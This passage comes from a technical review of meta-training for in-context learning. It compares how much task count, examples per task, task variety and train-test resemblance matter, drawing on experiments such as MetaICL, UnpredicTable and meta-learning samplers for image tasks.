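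Gu and colleagues come closest to testing that, in an experiment where they kept 24 tasks and added prompts, starting from 288, or 12 per task. For both of their learners, the error spiked when the number of prompts was about equal to the number of attention weights (about 1,000 for the feature learner and 312,000 for the kernel learner), instead of falling steadily. Near that point, a model can only just fit its training prompts, including their noise, and its predictions become erratic.

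Beyond the spike, extra prompts helped the feature learner only a little. Its error on unseen tasks had already fallen to 0.42 with about 37,000 prompts, and using 33 times as many reduced it by only a sixth. Language collections can be short of examples, but even the smallest run here gave the model about 12,300 examples of each task, in 12 prompts of 1,024 demonstrations each.

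## Why do results change when different training tasks are drawn?

In the regression experiments, every training task is a random vector from one known distribution, so any two large sets of tasks are much alike. Language tasks differ from one another far more. A random draw of four might contain four kinds of question answering, or three sentiment datasets and a task about database queries. Two models trained on the same number of tasks can therefore score quite differently on new ones, which makes it harder to compare adding tasks with adding examples.

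### Ten draws at each size

Min and colleagues drew ten random sets each of 7, 15 and 30 tasks from their collection of 61 training tasks. They trained a GPT-2 Large model on each set and compared the results with training on all 61. The average score on the 26 target tasks generally rose with the number of training tasks. But sets of the same size gave noticeably different scores, and the researchers concluded that the choice of training tasks has a substantial effect.

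A shortage of examples can't explain the lower average for small sets of tasks. Each task has about 13,400 examples, so even a set of seven has roughly 94,000.

Some of the spread is chance variation of the kind that the a/T term in the schools calculation describes. If each task contributes its own amount to the final score and the contributions average out, the spread between draws shrinks with the square root of T. Scores from sets of 30 tasks should then vary about 48% as much as scores from sets of 7. In this experiment the figure should be about 37%, because the larger sets overlap more. Two random sets of 30 out of 61 share about 15 tasks, while two sets of 7 usually share one or none.

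At 61 tasks there is no spread, since there is only one way to choose all of them. The result still depends partly on luck, because another team that gathered 61 datasets would end up with a different collection. Repeated draws from this collection cannot show how different that team's score would be.

### The search for helpful tasks

Min and colleagues suspected that some tasks were simply more useful than others. They drew 50 random sets of seven tasks, trained the channel version (which predicts the input from the answer) on each set, and looked at how the average score varied with the presence of each task, pair of tasks and triple. These were the five most helpful and five least helpful single tasks:

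| Most helpful | Least helpful |
|---|---|
| spotting offensive tweets | school reading comprehension (RACE-middle) |
| sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | everyday reasoning about short stories (Cosmos QA) |
| natural language inference (MNLI) | sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 classes (DBpedia) |
| working out what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande) | writing headlines (Gigaword) |
| questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | turning questions into database queries (WikiSQL) |

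The researchers could partly explain why some training tasks helped more than others. High-quality datasets on varied subjects often helped, such as those in GLUE, a language understanding benchmark that includes SST-2 and MNLI. Datasets designed to cause model errors often did not help, and neither did WikiSQL, which is unlike everything else in the collection. The researchers had no good explanation for why many sentiment datasets were particularly helpful when only 3 of the 26 target tasks involve sentiment, or why DBpedia, Cosmos QA and RACE-middle were unhelpful despite having no obvious flaws. They warn that a training task's usefulness probably depends on the target tasks, so these results don't show that any task is helpful or unhelpful in general.

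The list of targets supports the warning. Five of the 26 involve deciding whether a text is hateful, and the helpful tasks, pairs and triples include three datasets about hateful or offensive language. Another four targets are natural language inference tasks, as is MNLI.

Chance probably explains some of the list too. With 50 sets of seven tasks, each task appears in only about six sets. A given pair appears in 0.6 sets on average and a given triple in 0.05, so most results for pairs and triples come from a single training run. The five worst pairs and five worst triples all come from the same five tasks, and the best pairs and triples together involve exactly seven tasks. One unusually bad set and one unusually good set could have produced both lists.

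The results for single tasks are only slightly more reliable. With about six runs per task, even if all 61 tasks were equally useful, the best-looking one would seem to raise the score by roughly one standard deviation of the scores across sets, just by chance.

### Good for one target, bad for another

Cosmos QA was one of the least helpful tasks in that search but the most helpful in another. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Benefits of Training Expert Language Models over Instruction Tuning*, trained 296 "experts" from a T5 model with 3 billion weights. Each expert learned one wording of one of 36 datasets. They compared the experts with T0-3B, a model of the same size trained on nearly all of the same datasets together. The tests used instructions and no demonstrations.

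On 11 unseen datasets, only seven of the 296 experts had a higher average score than T0-3B. Training on a single task picked at random is therefore almost always worse than training on the whole collection, which fits the rising average in Min and colleagues' experiment. But the Cosmos QA expert scored 54.6 against T0-3B's 51.4. Jang and colleagues chose it for its score on those same 11 datasets, which can favour an expert that did well by chance, but it also beat T0-3B on 13 other tasks, 48.1 to 46.8.

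The Cosmos QA expert's advantage came from three of the 11 datasets, which ask for the most sensible continuation of a sentence or story. It led by 12 to 17 points on those three and trailed by an average of one point on the other eight. Cosmos QA consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, so training on it is close practice for choosing a sensible continuation.

The expert trained to summarise chat conversations showed the reverse pattern. It was the best on eight unseen tasks that involve writing text, scoring 44.8 against T0-3B's 38.0, but it was 9 points behind T0-3B on the 11 classification datasets. Choosing the best expert for each of those 11 datasets would have given an average of 63.4. This is an upper limit, because finding the best expert requires the test scores, but it shows how much the usefulness of a training task varies with the target task.

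Some training tasks may hurt performance on any target task. One candidate is the LAMA relation about continents, which rewards copying "Antarctica" from the demonstrations. If drawn, it makes up a third of the training in a set of three relations but only a thirtieth in a set of 30.

A larger draw is also more likely to include a task that resembles the target, as with Huang and colleagues' relations. Suppose that 4 of 61 training tasks closely resemble a target. A random set of 7 includes at least one of them 39% of the time, and a set of 30 does 94% of the time. The average score on that target would rise with T even if the model learned nothing from the other tasks.

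### A theory of alignment

*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* works out the effect of resemblance exactly for in-context linear regression. Each task is again a vector of d hidden weights, and the model is a one-layer transformer with a simplified, linear form of attention. The training tasks are T vectors from a normal distribution with covariance C_train, a matrix that records how much the vectors vary in each direction. The target tasks come from a distribution with a different covariance, C_test. When d, T, the number of prompts and their length are all large, the error on target tasks is about

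$$e_{\text{scalar}}+\frac{1}{d}\,\mathrm{tr}\left(C_{\text{test}}\,K\right)$$

The second term measures misalignment. The matrix K depends only on C_train, the number of training tasks, the amount of data and the noise. It is large in directions where the training tasks vary little and small where they vary a lot. The trace, tr, adds up the products over all directions, so the term is large when the targets vary mostly in directions where the training tasks vary little. The first term depends on the targets only through their total variance, so two sets of targets with the same total variance differ in error only because of their alignment with the training tasks.

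The researchers also tried a simpler version of the measure, which is easier to work out by hand. If the training and target tasks vary along the same axes and there are very many training tasks, it is

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{c_i}{r_i+\sigma}$$

Here c_i is the variance of the targets in direction i and r_i is the variance of the training tasks in that direction. σ is an effective noise level, which falls as prompts get longer. With fewer training tasks, the formula multiplies every r_i by the same number below 1. Take two directions, with training variances of 1.5 and 0.5, and σ = 0.5:

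| Target tasks vary | c₁ | c₂ | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| only in the direction the training tasks favour | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| exactly as the training tasks do | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| only in the direction the training tasks neglect | 0 | 2 | 1.00 |

Targets from the training distribution are not the easiest ones, because some of them lie in the neglected direction. In the full theory, too, the error for a fixed total variance is lowest when all the targets lie in the direction where the training tasks vary most, provided there are enough prompts.

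The formula's main prediction is that adding training tasks steadily lowers the error when the targets match the training distribution well. When they match it badly, adding tasks can lower the error over one range of task counts and raise it over another, or raise it throughout. Simulations with 120 directions agreed closely with the formula.

Results probably change with the draw because a model trained on few tasks responds only to the few directions those tasks cover. Each added task makes the model respond to more directions, and each direction lets some noise from the demonstrations into the answer. The gain in accuracy outweighs this noise for targets well aligned with the training tasks, but targets in directions the training tasks barely use get the extra noise and almost none of the gain.

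The researchers then trained an ordinary two-layer transformer on problems with 20 directions and tested it on many target distributions. The full measure predicted the order of the errors with a rank correlation of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match, and the simpler version reached 0.98. A cruder measure that compares the two distributions but ignores the number of tasks and the length of the prompts reached 0.96, so the resemblance between the distributions accounted for most of the predictive power in this test.

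When there were few training tasks, the formula gave lower errors for tasks concentrated in fewer directions than for tasks drawn from the target distribution. In that case, a model does better by learning the main directions well than by learning all of them weakly. This advantage shrank as tasks were added, and too much concentration increased the error.

This is hard to apply to language because nobody knows the directions in which language tasks vary, so nobody can write down the two covariance matrices. The formula also assumes so many tasks and directions that the effects of any particular draw average out. It describes the difference between two distributions of tasks, while the draws in Min and colleagues' experiment all came from one collection. Applying it to those draws means inferring that a set of seven very different tasks may be so lopsided that it behaves like a sample from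 its own distribution.

### Earthquake recordings

Myren, Parikh and Klein (2026), in *Meta-Learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification*, found an effect of alignment in a very different setting. Their networks, with at most 274,000 weights, had to decide whether a five-second recording of ground movement contained an earthquake signal. They trained the networks with Reptile and FOMAML, variants of MAML that need less computation, so the networks learn a new task by adjusting their weights.

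The researchers simulated 243 tasks by varying five properties of the source and the ground, with three settings for each. To measure how similar two tasks were, they trained a network on each and compared the networks' internal activations on the same recordings. They then grouped the tasks into a tree in which similar tasks share a branch. They set aside one large branch of 102 tasks for testing and used the other 141 for training and validation. A second test set had 35 tasks made from real earthquake recordings.

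The study compared two ways of choosing the training tasks. Uniform sampling gave every task the same chance. Diverse sampling halved a task's chance at each fork between the root of the tree and the task, so a task three forks down had a weight of 1/8 and one eight forks down had 1/256. Tasks with many near-duplicates therefore came up less often. Diverse sampling added no new tasks and only changed how often the network saw each one.

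Diverse sampling lowered accuracy on the simulated test tasks and raised it on the real recordings. The similarity measure matched both results. Diverse sampling put more weight on training tasks unlike the targets for the simulated tests, and on training tasks like the targets for the real recordings. Myren and colleagues trained 20 networks for each combination of settings, so random variation in training is an unlikely explanation.

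The evidence that similarity is the cause is weaker, because it comes from only two test sets. The similarity measure is also incomplete, since the networks adapted more slowly to the real recordings than to the simulated tests, even though the recordings scored as moderately similar to the training tasks. The study varied the number of examples per task but not the number of tasks, so it cannot show whether the choice of sampling would matter less with more tasks.

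### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison of task count with examples per task can easily go wrong if it uses a single draw of tasks. To take invented numbers, suppose that cutting the number of tasks lowers scores by 5 points on average, that cutting the examples per task lowers them by 2, and that results for small sets of tasks vary between draws with a standard deviation of 3. With one draw, cutting tasks would appear less harmful than cutting examples about one time in six, and the gap would appear at least twice its true size equally often. Averaging five draws, as Huang and colleagues did, reduces the chance of getting the order wrong to about one in eighty. Anyone who repeats the draws can estimate the real spread and work out how many are enough.

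Researchers can measure the effect of examples more precisely by training two models on the same set of tasks, one with all the examples and one with an eighth of them. An unusually good set of tasks raises both scores, so most of the variation between draws cancels in the difference. If scores have a standard deviation of 3 points across draws and the two scores have a correlation of 0.8, the difference has a standard deviation of 1.9 points, compared with 4.2 if each model is trained on a separate draw. Five pairs then give as much precision as 25 unpaired comparisons. Repeating this with different numbers of tasks would also show whether extra examples matter more when tasks are scarce, which Huang and colleagues' two series could not show.

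To measure the effect of task count, researchers can build larger sets by adding tasks to a smaller one, as Iyer and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues did. If the smallest set happens to contain unusually good tasks, the tasks added later will look less useful. Repeating the experiment from several random starting sets would show whether the drop Iyer and colleagues found between 1,024 and 1,531 tasks was due only to the order in which tasks were added.

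Repeating the draw of training tasks does not remove the effect of which targets a study tests on. Myren and colleagues would have found that diverse sampling hurts if they had tested only on simulated recordings, and that it helps if they had tested only on real ones, whether they did 20 runs or 200. A study should therefore test on several sets of targets and report the results for each separately. It could also measure how closely each draw resembles each set of targets, then check whether large draws still beat small ones that resemble the targets equally well.

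## Does variety among tasks matter apart from their number?

Larger collections of tasks are usually more varied, so most experiments on task count can't separate the effects of number and variety. One experiment compared equal numbers of tasks, and 13 varied tasks helped a language model far more than 13 similar ones. But in another experiment, tasks from a single website helped slightly more than 40 varied datasets, and with images, extra variety rarely helped.

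### Thirteen varied tasks against thirteen similar ones

Min and colleagues picked two sets of 13 tasks from their 61 training tasks, with four tasks in both sets. The varied set covers reading comprehension, factual recall, natural language inference, paraphrase, pronouns, sentiment, topics and offensive language. The similar set covers only sentiment and emotion, topics, and offensive language. The researchers trained GPT-2 Large on each set and tested it on their 26 target tasks.

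| Version | Untuned | After 13 similar tasks | After 13 varied tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 16 demonstrations | 38.2 | 38.8 | 45.6 |
| Channel, 16 demonstrations | 42.9 | 45.3 | 47.2 |
| Standard, no demonstrations | 34.9 | 29.9 | 35.2 |
| Channel, no demonstrations | 36.8 | 38.3 | 41.6 |

For the standard version, training on similar tasks barely helped, while training on varied ones added more than 7 points. The gap was much smaller for the channel version. Varied training also made the standard version less sensitive to the choice of demonstrations. With the worst of five sets of demonstrations, it scored 43.4 after varied training, compared with 35.4 after either training on similar tasks or no training.

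The standard version scored higher with the 13 varied tasks than with the full collection of 61 (43.3), while the channel version scored higher with all 61 (49.1). Scores generally rose with the number of randomly chosen tasks, so the varied set was probably an unusually good one, and variety may not be the only reason.

The diverse set contains all five of the tasks that were most helpful in the researchers' search over random sets of seven, while the similar set contains two. A random draw of 13 tasks from 61 would include all five only about once in 4,600 draws. If the search guided the choice of tasks, part of the gap comes from picking tasks that had already done well on the same targets. The comparison also used only one set of each kind, although Min and colleagues had found that sets of the same size can give quite different scores.

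The varied set also resembles the targets more closely than the similar set does. Ten of the 26 targets are multiple-choice questions, four are natural language inference and two are paraphrase. The varied set has several tasks of these kinds, while the similar set has none. Variety may therefore have helped by making it more likely that each target had a similar task in training, rather than by teaching the model a more general skill.

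Min and colleagues' other experiments suggest how much resemblance between training and test tasks can matter. On 22 question-answering tasks, the standard version scored 46.0 after training on 37 other question-answering tasks and 38.5 after training on 33 tasks of other kinds, below the untuned model's 40.1. The second training set was, if anything, more varied, since it included summarisation, sentiment, fact-checking and inference. On 20 classification tasks, the standard version scored 43.4 after training on other classification tasks and 38.1 after training on tasks of other kinds. These gaps are about as large as the 6.8 points between the varied and similar sets.

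The channel version's scores depended less on how closely the training tasks resembled the target tasks. On classification targets, it scored 50.7 after training on classification tasks and 50.6 after training on other kinds. On question answering targets, it scored 44.9 after training on question answering tasks and 41.9 after training on other kinds. This may be why it also lost less from training on similar tasks.

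An easier way to add variety is to word the same task in several ways. Min and colleagues tried this with 32 training tasks and 12 target tasks. Going from one written instruction per task to an average of 8.3 raised the standard version's score from 42.6 to 43.2 and the channel version's from 45.3 to 46.9. The gains were larger without demonstrations, from 32.6 to 37.1 for the standard version and from 30.6 to 36.0 for the channel version, so varied wording apparently helps most when the model has only the instruction.

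### Turning web tables into tasks

The largest test of variety comes from Chan, Pieler and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Adaptation Works with UnpredicTable Data*. They built 413,299 tasks automatically from tables on the internet, using a simple procedure:

1. Take a table in which each row describes one item and each column gives one of its attributes.
2. Choose a column to be the answer.
3. Join the other columns, each labelled with its header, to form the input.
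4. Do the same for every other column, so that a table with three columns gives three tasks.

A table of national dishes could produce this task:

```
[Country] Hungary [Main ingredient] beef [Dish] → goulash
[Country] Japan [Main ingredient] rice [Dish] → sushi
[Country] Switzerland [Main ingredient] cheese [Dish] →
```

The same table also gives a task of naming the country and one of naming the ingredient.

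Chan and colleagues started with about 50 million tables collected in 2015. After dropping the short and non-English ones, they turned the remaining 2 million or so into 5.6 million candidate tasks. They removed tasks in which the same input had two different answers, or in which nearly every answer was the same. They also allowed at most 2,500 tasks per website, because one site of college reviews would otherwise have supplied 41% of the collection. The final tasks come from 23,744 websites, and most have fewer than 50 examples.

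This is nearly the opposite of an ordinary language collection, which has a few dozen tasks with thousands of examples each. Chan and colleagues used the same method and model, GPT-2 Large, as Min and colleagues, so the results are easy to compare. They trained the model on 5,000 of the tasks, with at most 10 examples each, and it improved on all five groups of targets. On classification it scored 46.1, better than the 43.4 that Min and colleagues got by training on other classification tasks. On natural language inference it scored only 36.3, compared with 49.0 after training on curated tasks of other kinds.

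### More tables, and tables from more websites

Chan and colleagues then varied the number of table tasks, keeping N at 10 or below and repeating each run with three random seeds. Scores did not improve above 40 tasks and fell beyond 5,000. The researchers don't explain the fall, but it may be partly due to longer training on text very unlike the target tasks, since each model made up to five passes through its data and larger sets made each pass longer.

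For 40 curated language datasets, the researchers varied the number of examples instead. With 10 examples per dataset, training on the curated datasets beat training on 40 table tasks by about 1 point. With 1,250 examples per dataset, the average gain over the untuned model was 6.7 points. All the varied training sets, whether from tables or curated data, produced gains of between 5 and 7 points, so using 125 times as many examples per dataset added about 2 points at most. This is in line with the plateau at 64 examples that Wang and colleagues found with many more tasks.

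Chan and colleagues tested variety by making a version of the collection with only one task per website. This version should be more varied, because tasks from the same site tend to be alike. It did about as well as the ordinary version at equal sizes, and they concluded that variety was not important.

This was a weak test, because the ordinary version was already varied. No site has more than 2,500 (0.6%) of the 413,299 tasks, so two tasks drawn at random almost never come from the same site. Even in a draw of 5,000, the largest sites would supply about 30 tasks each, so limiting each site to one task changes such a sample very little.

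The tasks in both versions also differ mainly in subject. In every task, the model fills in a missing table cell, and the layout is the same whether the table lists cookies or national dishes. Min and colleagues' two sets differed in what the model had to do (judge whether one sentence follows from another, answer a question about a passage, or label a review), so the two experiments tested different kinds of variety.

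### The best of ninety training sets

Chan and colleagues also built narrow training sets: 20 with tasks from one website each, 30 with tables of similar content, and 20 with a single curated dataset each. Results from these sets varied much more than results from the mixed sets. The best set came from support.google.com, Google's help pages, where a typical task is to match a user's problem to the recommended action.

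| | 5,000 table tasks | 40 curated datasets | support.google.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | up to 50,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Average change over 52 targets | +5.6 | +6.7 | +7.5 |
| Median change | +2.8 | +3.5 | +3.6 |
| Targets that improved | 33 | 32 | 37 |
| Largest fall on one target | −17.3 | −12.5 | −10.0 |

The help pages did better than the curated datasets on every measure with a fifth as much data, but their lead was only 0.8 points on average and 0.1 at the median. The averages depend heavily on a few targets, as a fifth of the targets supplied 60 to 80% of the total improvement. When sorting news articles into four topics, for example, the untuned model scored 13%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and the median training set raised this to 42%.

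The comparison also favours the help pages because Chan and colleagues scored 90 training sets on the same 52 targets. If all 90 were equally good and their measured scores varied by chance, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best would beat the average by about 2.5 points. The sets were not equally good, since two of the curated datasets (on physical common sense and on question topics) made the model worse. But picking the winner afterwards could easily produce a lead of 0.8 points. A fairer test would choose the website on one group of targets and score it on another. The researchers could have chosen it using the 50 separate development tasks on which they chose training settings.

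It would have been hard to predict which set would help most. Four of the five most helpful sets were about software, although none of the target tasks were. Tables from flashcard sites and Wikipedia, which look more useful, gave below-average gains. The researchers also sorted 2,000 tasks by hand into high, middle and low quality and trained on 200 of each. The high-quality and low-quality sets differed by less than a point, and the high-quality set did no better than randomly chosen tasks. Choosing a narrow set is therefore risky without the resources to test many of them, whereas the mixed sets reliably gained at least 5 points.

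The narrow sets also contain more tasks than they seem to. The help-page set has 10,000 examples, and most table tasks have fewer than 50, so it probably contains hundreds of tasks. One of the best single curated datasets was LAMA's collection of Wikidata facts, which mixes 41 relations that Huang and colleagues counted as separate tasks. Their success suggests that a model can do without variety in subject when it has many tasks, but it does not show that a handful of similar tasks is enough.

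Chan and colleagues also tested other models and benchmarks, and there the curated tasks raised scores more than the table tasks did. On FLEX, a benchmark for learning from few examples, training on 5,000 table tasks raised a question-answering model's average score from 69.3 to 70.7, while training on the benchmark's own 11 tasks raised it to 77.9. FLEX's designers chose training and test tasks with overlapping subjects and types, so here a few tasks that resembled the targets helped more than a collection hundreds of times larger. On CrossFit, where the models adapt by changing their weights, the average was 46.7 with no training on other tasks, 47.8 after table tasks and 49.1 after 120 curated ones.

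### Choosing image tasks for variety

Image recognition allows tighter control over which tasks a model sees. Kumar, Deleu and Bengio (2022), in *The Effect of Diversity in Meta-Learning*, compared eight ways of choosing training tasks for six learning methods, including MAML. In the main tests, each model had to tell five categories apart after seeing one picture of each, so random guessing would score 20%.

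Kumar and colleagues measured the variety of categories in a task geometrically. A trained network turns each category into a list of numbers, which they treated as an arrow, and their measure is the squared volume of the shape the arrows span. With two numbers per category, the arrows (1, 0) and (0, 1) span a square of area 1, so the measure is 1. The arrows (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) point in more similar directions and span a parallelogram of area 0.6, so the measure is 0.36. The researchers extended this measure to the tasks in a batch, and then to whole batches.

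On a scale where ordinary random sampling scores 1, repeating one task throughout training scores 0. A sampler that picks dissimilar categories scores about 12.9, and one that updates its choices as the model learns scores 12.4.

The extra variety barely improved accuracy. On miniImageNet, MAML scored 48.9% with random sampling and 48.1% and 49.0% with the two variety-seeking samplers. Across three image collections and six methods, these samplers beat random sampling by more than half a point in only one of 36 comparisons. Sometimes they lowered accuracy substantially. On miniImageNet, for example, the method MetaOptNet fell from 55.0% to 48.3% with the sampler that updates its choices.

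Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model of limited capacity does worse when it has to fit categories that lie far apart. They compare this to drawing one straight line through two separate clouds of points, where the best single line can slope the opposite way from the trend inside each cloud. They illustrate this possible explanation with diagrams but don't test it on the networks themselves.

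### Too little variety

The effect of cutting variety below random sampling depended on how far the cut went. MAML scored only 36.7% on miniImageNet when it trained on one task throughout, with new pictures of the same five categories each time. It scored 48.8%, as good as random sampling, when it trained on one batch of tasks throughout. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a tiny part of the data can be enough, and question the need for more tasks.

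That conclusion does not follow from the miniImageNet result. miniImageNet has only 64 training categories, and a batch of 32 tasks with five random categories each includes about 59 of them on average, so a model trained on one repeated batch still covers nearly all of them. The other collections are a better test, because they have hundreds of categories and a batch contains at most 160. On those collections, most methods lost between 0 and 2 points when one batch was repeated. CNAPs, which trained with only 16 tasks per batch, lost 4 to 5 points, and another method lost 19 on a collection of handwritten characters.

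Comparing two of the samplers also gives evidence on examples per task. Both move to a new task with every batch, but one uses the task once and the other repeats it many times with different pictures. Repeating the task raised MAML's score on miniImageNet from 41.8% to 48.2%, partly because it provided more data per training step. With longer training on the single-use sampler, three of the six methods matched or beat their scores with the repeating sampler. Limiting the pool of tasks during this longer training made little difference.

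When models had to learn wave-shaped curves from five points, MAML's error was lower after training on one repeated task (0.79) than after training on randomly sampled tasks (0.94). Kumar and colleagues call this astonishing, and it is hard to reconcile with the large drop in performance from repeating one image task.

Wang, Qiang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Task Sampler Learning for Meta-Learning*, replied with experiments on more methods and more kinds of problem. They wrongly list Kumar and colleagues among those who assume that variety helps, and their own results largely agree with the earlier ones. They found that no single way of choosing tasks for variety works best in every case. They add that too much or too little variety can hurt, because the model then either learns too little or does worse on the test tasks as training continues.

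In their most useful experiment, they trained models on miniImageNet and tested them on pictures of bird species and of places such as rooms and landscapes. The table averages results for the six methods they tested in all three settings. The first row gives accuracy, and the others give the change from random sampling in percentage points.

| Choice of training tasks | miniImageNet | Birds | Places |
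|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.2 | 36.1 | 31.8 |
| One task repeated | −13.7 | −6.9 | −9.7 |
| One batch of tasks repeated | −2.7 | −3.5 | −5.6 |
| Chosen for high variety | −1.9 | −2.0 | −2.4 |

Models trained on one repeated batch lost 5% of their accuracy on miniImageNet, 10% on birds and 18% on places. So a limited set of tasks hurts more when the test images come from a different collection than the training images. Kumar and colleagues' own results show the same pattern. When they trained on eight collections and tested on traffic signs, which no model had seen in training, repeating one batch lowered the accuracy of CNAPs from 52.8% to 39.7% and that of Reptile from 48.9% to 41.6%. The accuracy of three other methods changed by less than 2 points.

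Choosing tasks for high variety did not beat random sampling, even on birds and places. Random sampling from a broad collection probably provides nearly all the variety these methods can use.

Wang, Qiang and colleagues propose a sampler that weights each task by its variety, its difficulty and its entropy, their measure of how tightly the pictures in each category cluster. A small network learns the weights during training. With this sampler, MAML's accuracy rose from 48.5% to 51.9% on miniImageNet and from 33.6% to 36.0% on birds. The reasons for the gains are less clear. According to their theory, low-entropy tasks should be better for training, but in their experiments the models often did best on high-entropy tasks.

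### Comparing the language results on the same targets

The two language experiments look less contradictory when compared directly, because they share a base model and 26 targets. All scores below are for the standard version with 16 demonstrations.

| Training set | T | N | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 38.2 |
| Similar curated tasks | 13 | over 10,000 | 38.8 |
| All curated tasks | 61 | about 13,400 | 43.3 |
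| Web tables | 5,000 | up to 10 | 43.7 |
| Varied curated tasks | 13 | over 10,000 | 45.6 |

Training on the web tables works as well as training on the 61 curated tasks, with 50,000 examples instead of 819,200, even though a table task can supply at most nine demonstrations per training prompt. Of the training sets compared here, only the 13 similar tasks failed to help. With so few tasks, most of which ask for a feeling or a topic, the model sees only a handful of rules. The tables share a single layout but contain thousands of different rules. One table may ask for a dish, another for a country or a keyboard shortcut.

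Variety in subject therefore seems to matter little once there are many tasks, while variety in what the tasks require seems to matter more when there are few. The evidence for the second point in language is limited to one pair of training sets, and the better set also resembled the target tasks more closely. The string-rewriting experiments isolate the effect better, because transformers trained on a single form of rule scored zero on less regular rules, no matter how many rules of that form they had seen.

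Training on the web tables also did little to improve natural language inference, perhaps because filling in cells rarely requires judging whether one sentence follows from another.

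## Does the model learn what is in its training tasks, or how to use examples?

Huang and colleagues inferred from their two series of cuts that meta-training depends little on each task's contents and more on the distribution of tasks. Learning a "distribution of tasks" can mean three different things, and cutting the number of tasks or examples does not separate them well. Experiments that change the labels in the prompt separate them better, and they suggest that ordinary meta-training mostly teaches small models the prompt format and the set of possible answers. Models learn to work out a rule from examples when their training leaves them no easier way to answer.

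### Three things a model could learn

Suppose a model trains on 30 classification tasks, one of which is to label film reviews "positive" or "negative".

The model could learn only the prompt format. It would then give the same kind of answer as the demonstrations, which here is one of the two label words.

The model could learn a skill that the tasks share. The most general such skill is comparing inputs with their answers to find the rule, which would help with any new task.

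The model could also learn the facts and rules specific to each task, such as the rule that "not bad" counts as praise.

Each possibility leads to different expectations for unseen tasks:

| Change | Only the format | Finding the rule | Each task's contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer examples per task (N) | little loss | little loss | loss on targets that resemble a training task |
| Fewer tasks (T) | little loss if the layout stays the same | large loss | loss on targets whose closest training task has gone |
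| Random words as labels in the test | falls to guessing | little loss | falls to guessing |
| Training tasks on an unrelated subject | little loss | little loss | most of the gain disappears |

These are extremes, and a real model probably learns some of each. Huang and colleagues' results fit "finding the rule" best, because training on fewer tasks still hurt performance even though the format was the same in every run. But the small drop in performance from cutting examples does not show that their models ignored the contents of the tasks.

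### Why 50 examples per task might be plenty

A simple rule takes few examples to learn. Suppose a learner has to pick the right rule from a list that also contains 1,000 wrong ones, each of which gives the right answer on 80% of inputs. Each example then has a 20% chance of ruling out any particular wrong rule, so an average of 0.8^N of the wrong rules fit all N examples. On average, that leaves about 107 wrong rules after 10 examples, about one after 30, and 0.02 after 49.

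This learner only learns the contents of its task, yet raising N from 49 to 390 would not help it. It would do worse only with fewer than about 30 examples, a range that Huang and colleagues did not test. The calculation depends on how subtle the rule is. If each wrong rule agreed with the right one on 95% of inputs, about 81 wrong rules would still fit all 49 examples, and more examples would help a lot.

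Unlike learning a rule, learning a fact such as the capital of France doesn't help a model work out others, such as the capital of Peru. Cutting the examples to an eighth therefore removes most of the facts the model could have learned. Huang and colleagues could not measure this loss, because all their target questions were about other relations. Their distillation result suggests that the contents of the training tasks do matter when the targets are among those tasks, since copying a teacher on general text helped only in that case.

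### Replacing the labels with random words

Replacing the labels with random words is a more direct test. If "apple" stands for praise and "orange" for criticism, a model cannot rely on what the labels mean and has to work out their use from the demonstrations. Min and colleagues tried this in their MetaICL experiments, using 43 classification tasks for training and 20 others as targets. They drew the new labels from a list of 61,569 common English words. In one version they replaced the labels only at test time, and in another they also replaced them during meta-training, choosing new random words for every prompt.

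| Training of the 770-million-weight model | Test with original labels | Test with random words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 30.5 |
| Meta-training with original labels | 43.4 | 30.1 |
| Meta-training with changing labels | 40.7 | 43.5 |

Random guessing scores 36.0. Scores can fall below that because the measure penalizes a model for giving the same answer every time, which these models probably often did.

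Ordinary meta-training added 6 points with the original labels and nothing when random words replaced them. The model had not learned to find a rule by comparing inputs with answers, at least not well enough to do so without help from the labels' meaning. Meta-training with changing labels added 13 points on random words but lost 2.7 points on the original labels. Both versions used the same number of tasks, so what the model learned depended on what the training prompts required. With fixed labels, a model can memorize that praise goes with "positive", which doesn't help when the labels change.

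The score of 43.5 is still only 7.5 points above guessing, and the researchers call the overall performance relatively poor. The channel version improved only from 36.5 to 39.5 on random words.

Huang and colleagues could not have run this test on their LAMA relations. A classification task reuses a few labels, so a demonstration can show what "apple" stands for. In "country to capital", almost every answer is different. If the demonstrations paired France with "apple" and Japan with "river", the prompt would not show which word to give for Peru.

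### Demonstrations with wrong labels

A complementary test keeps a task's usual label words but assigns them to the demonstrations at random. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) ran this test in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, using 16 demonstrations, six models with 774 million to 175 billion weights, and up to 26 datasets.

Putting random labels in the demonstrations lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks. The MetaICL model's scores fell the least, by 0.1 to 0.9 points, so its answers hardly depended on whether the demonstrations were correct.

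In a task with two labels, about half of the random labels are right by chance, so on nine of the datasets the researchers also tried demonstrations with only wrong labels. MetaICL kept 92% of its gain from demonstrations on classification tasks and 100% on multiple-choice tasks. GPT-J, an untuned model with 6 billion weights, lost nearly 10% on classification.

Min, Lyu and colleagues then removed other parts of the demonstrations to see what the models were using:

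- They replaced the inputs with random sentences from an unrelated collection and paired them with random labels. The standard MetaICL model kept 95% of its gain on classification and 82% on multiple-choice tasks.
- They replaced the labels with random English words, but still scored the models on the original labels. Models that predict the label directly lost 5 to 16 points.
- They showed only the inputs or only the labels. The models did about as badly as with no demonstrations, or worse.

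The MetaICL model therefore needed little more than input-label pairs in the right layout with the right label words. Min, Lyu and colleagues suggest that meta-training encourages a model to use the simplest parts of the prompt and ignore the rest, since the format is easier to exploit than the link between inputs and labels.

This strongly favours the format explanation, but only for tasks whose labels have a familiar meaning. The model could label reviews correctly after seeing wrong labels because it had already learned what "positive" means from ordinary text. Such a model might still need correct examples for a task with unfamiliar labels. The averages also combine datasets with very different results. On one set of financial news, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points.

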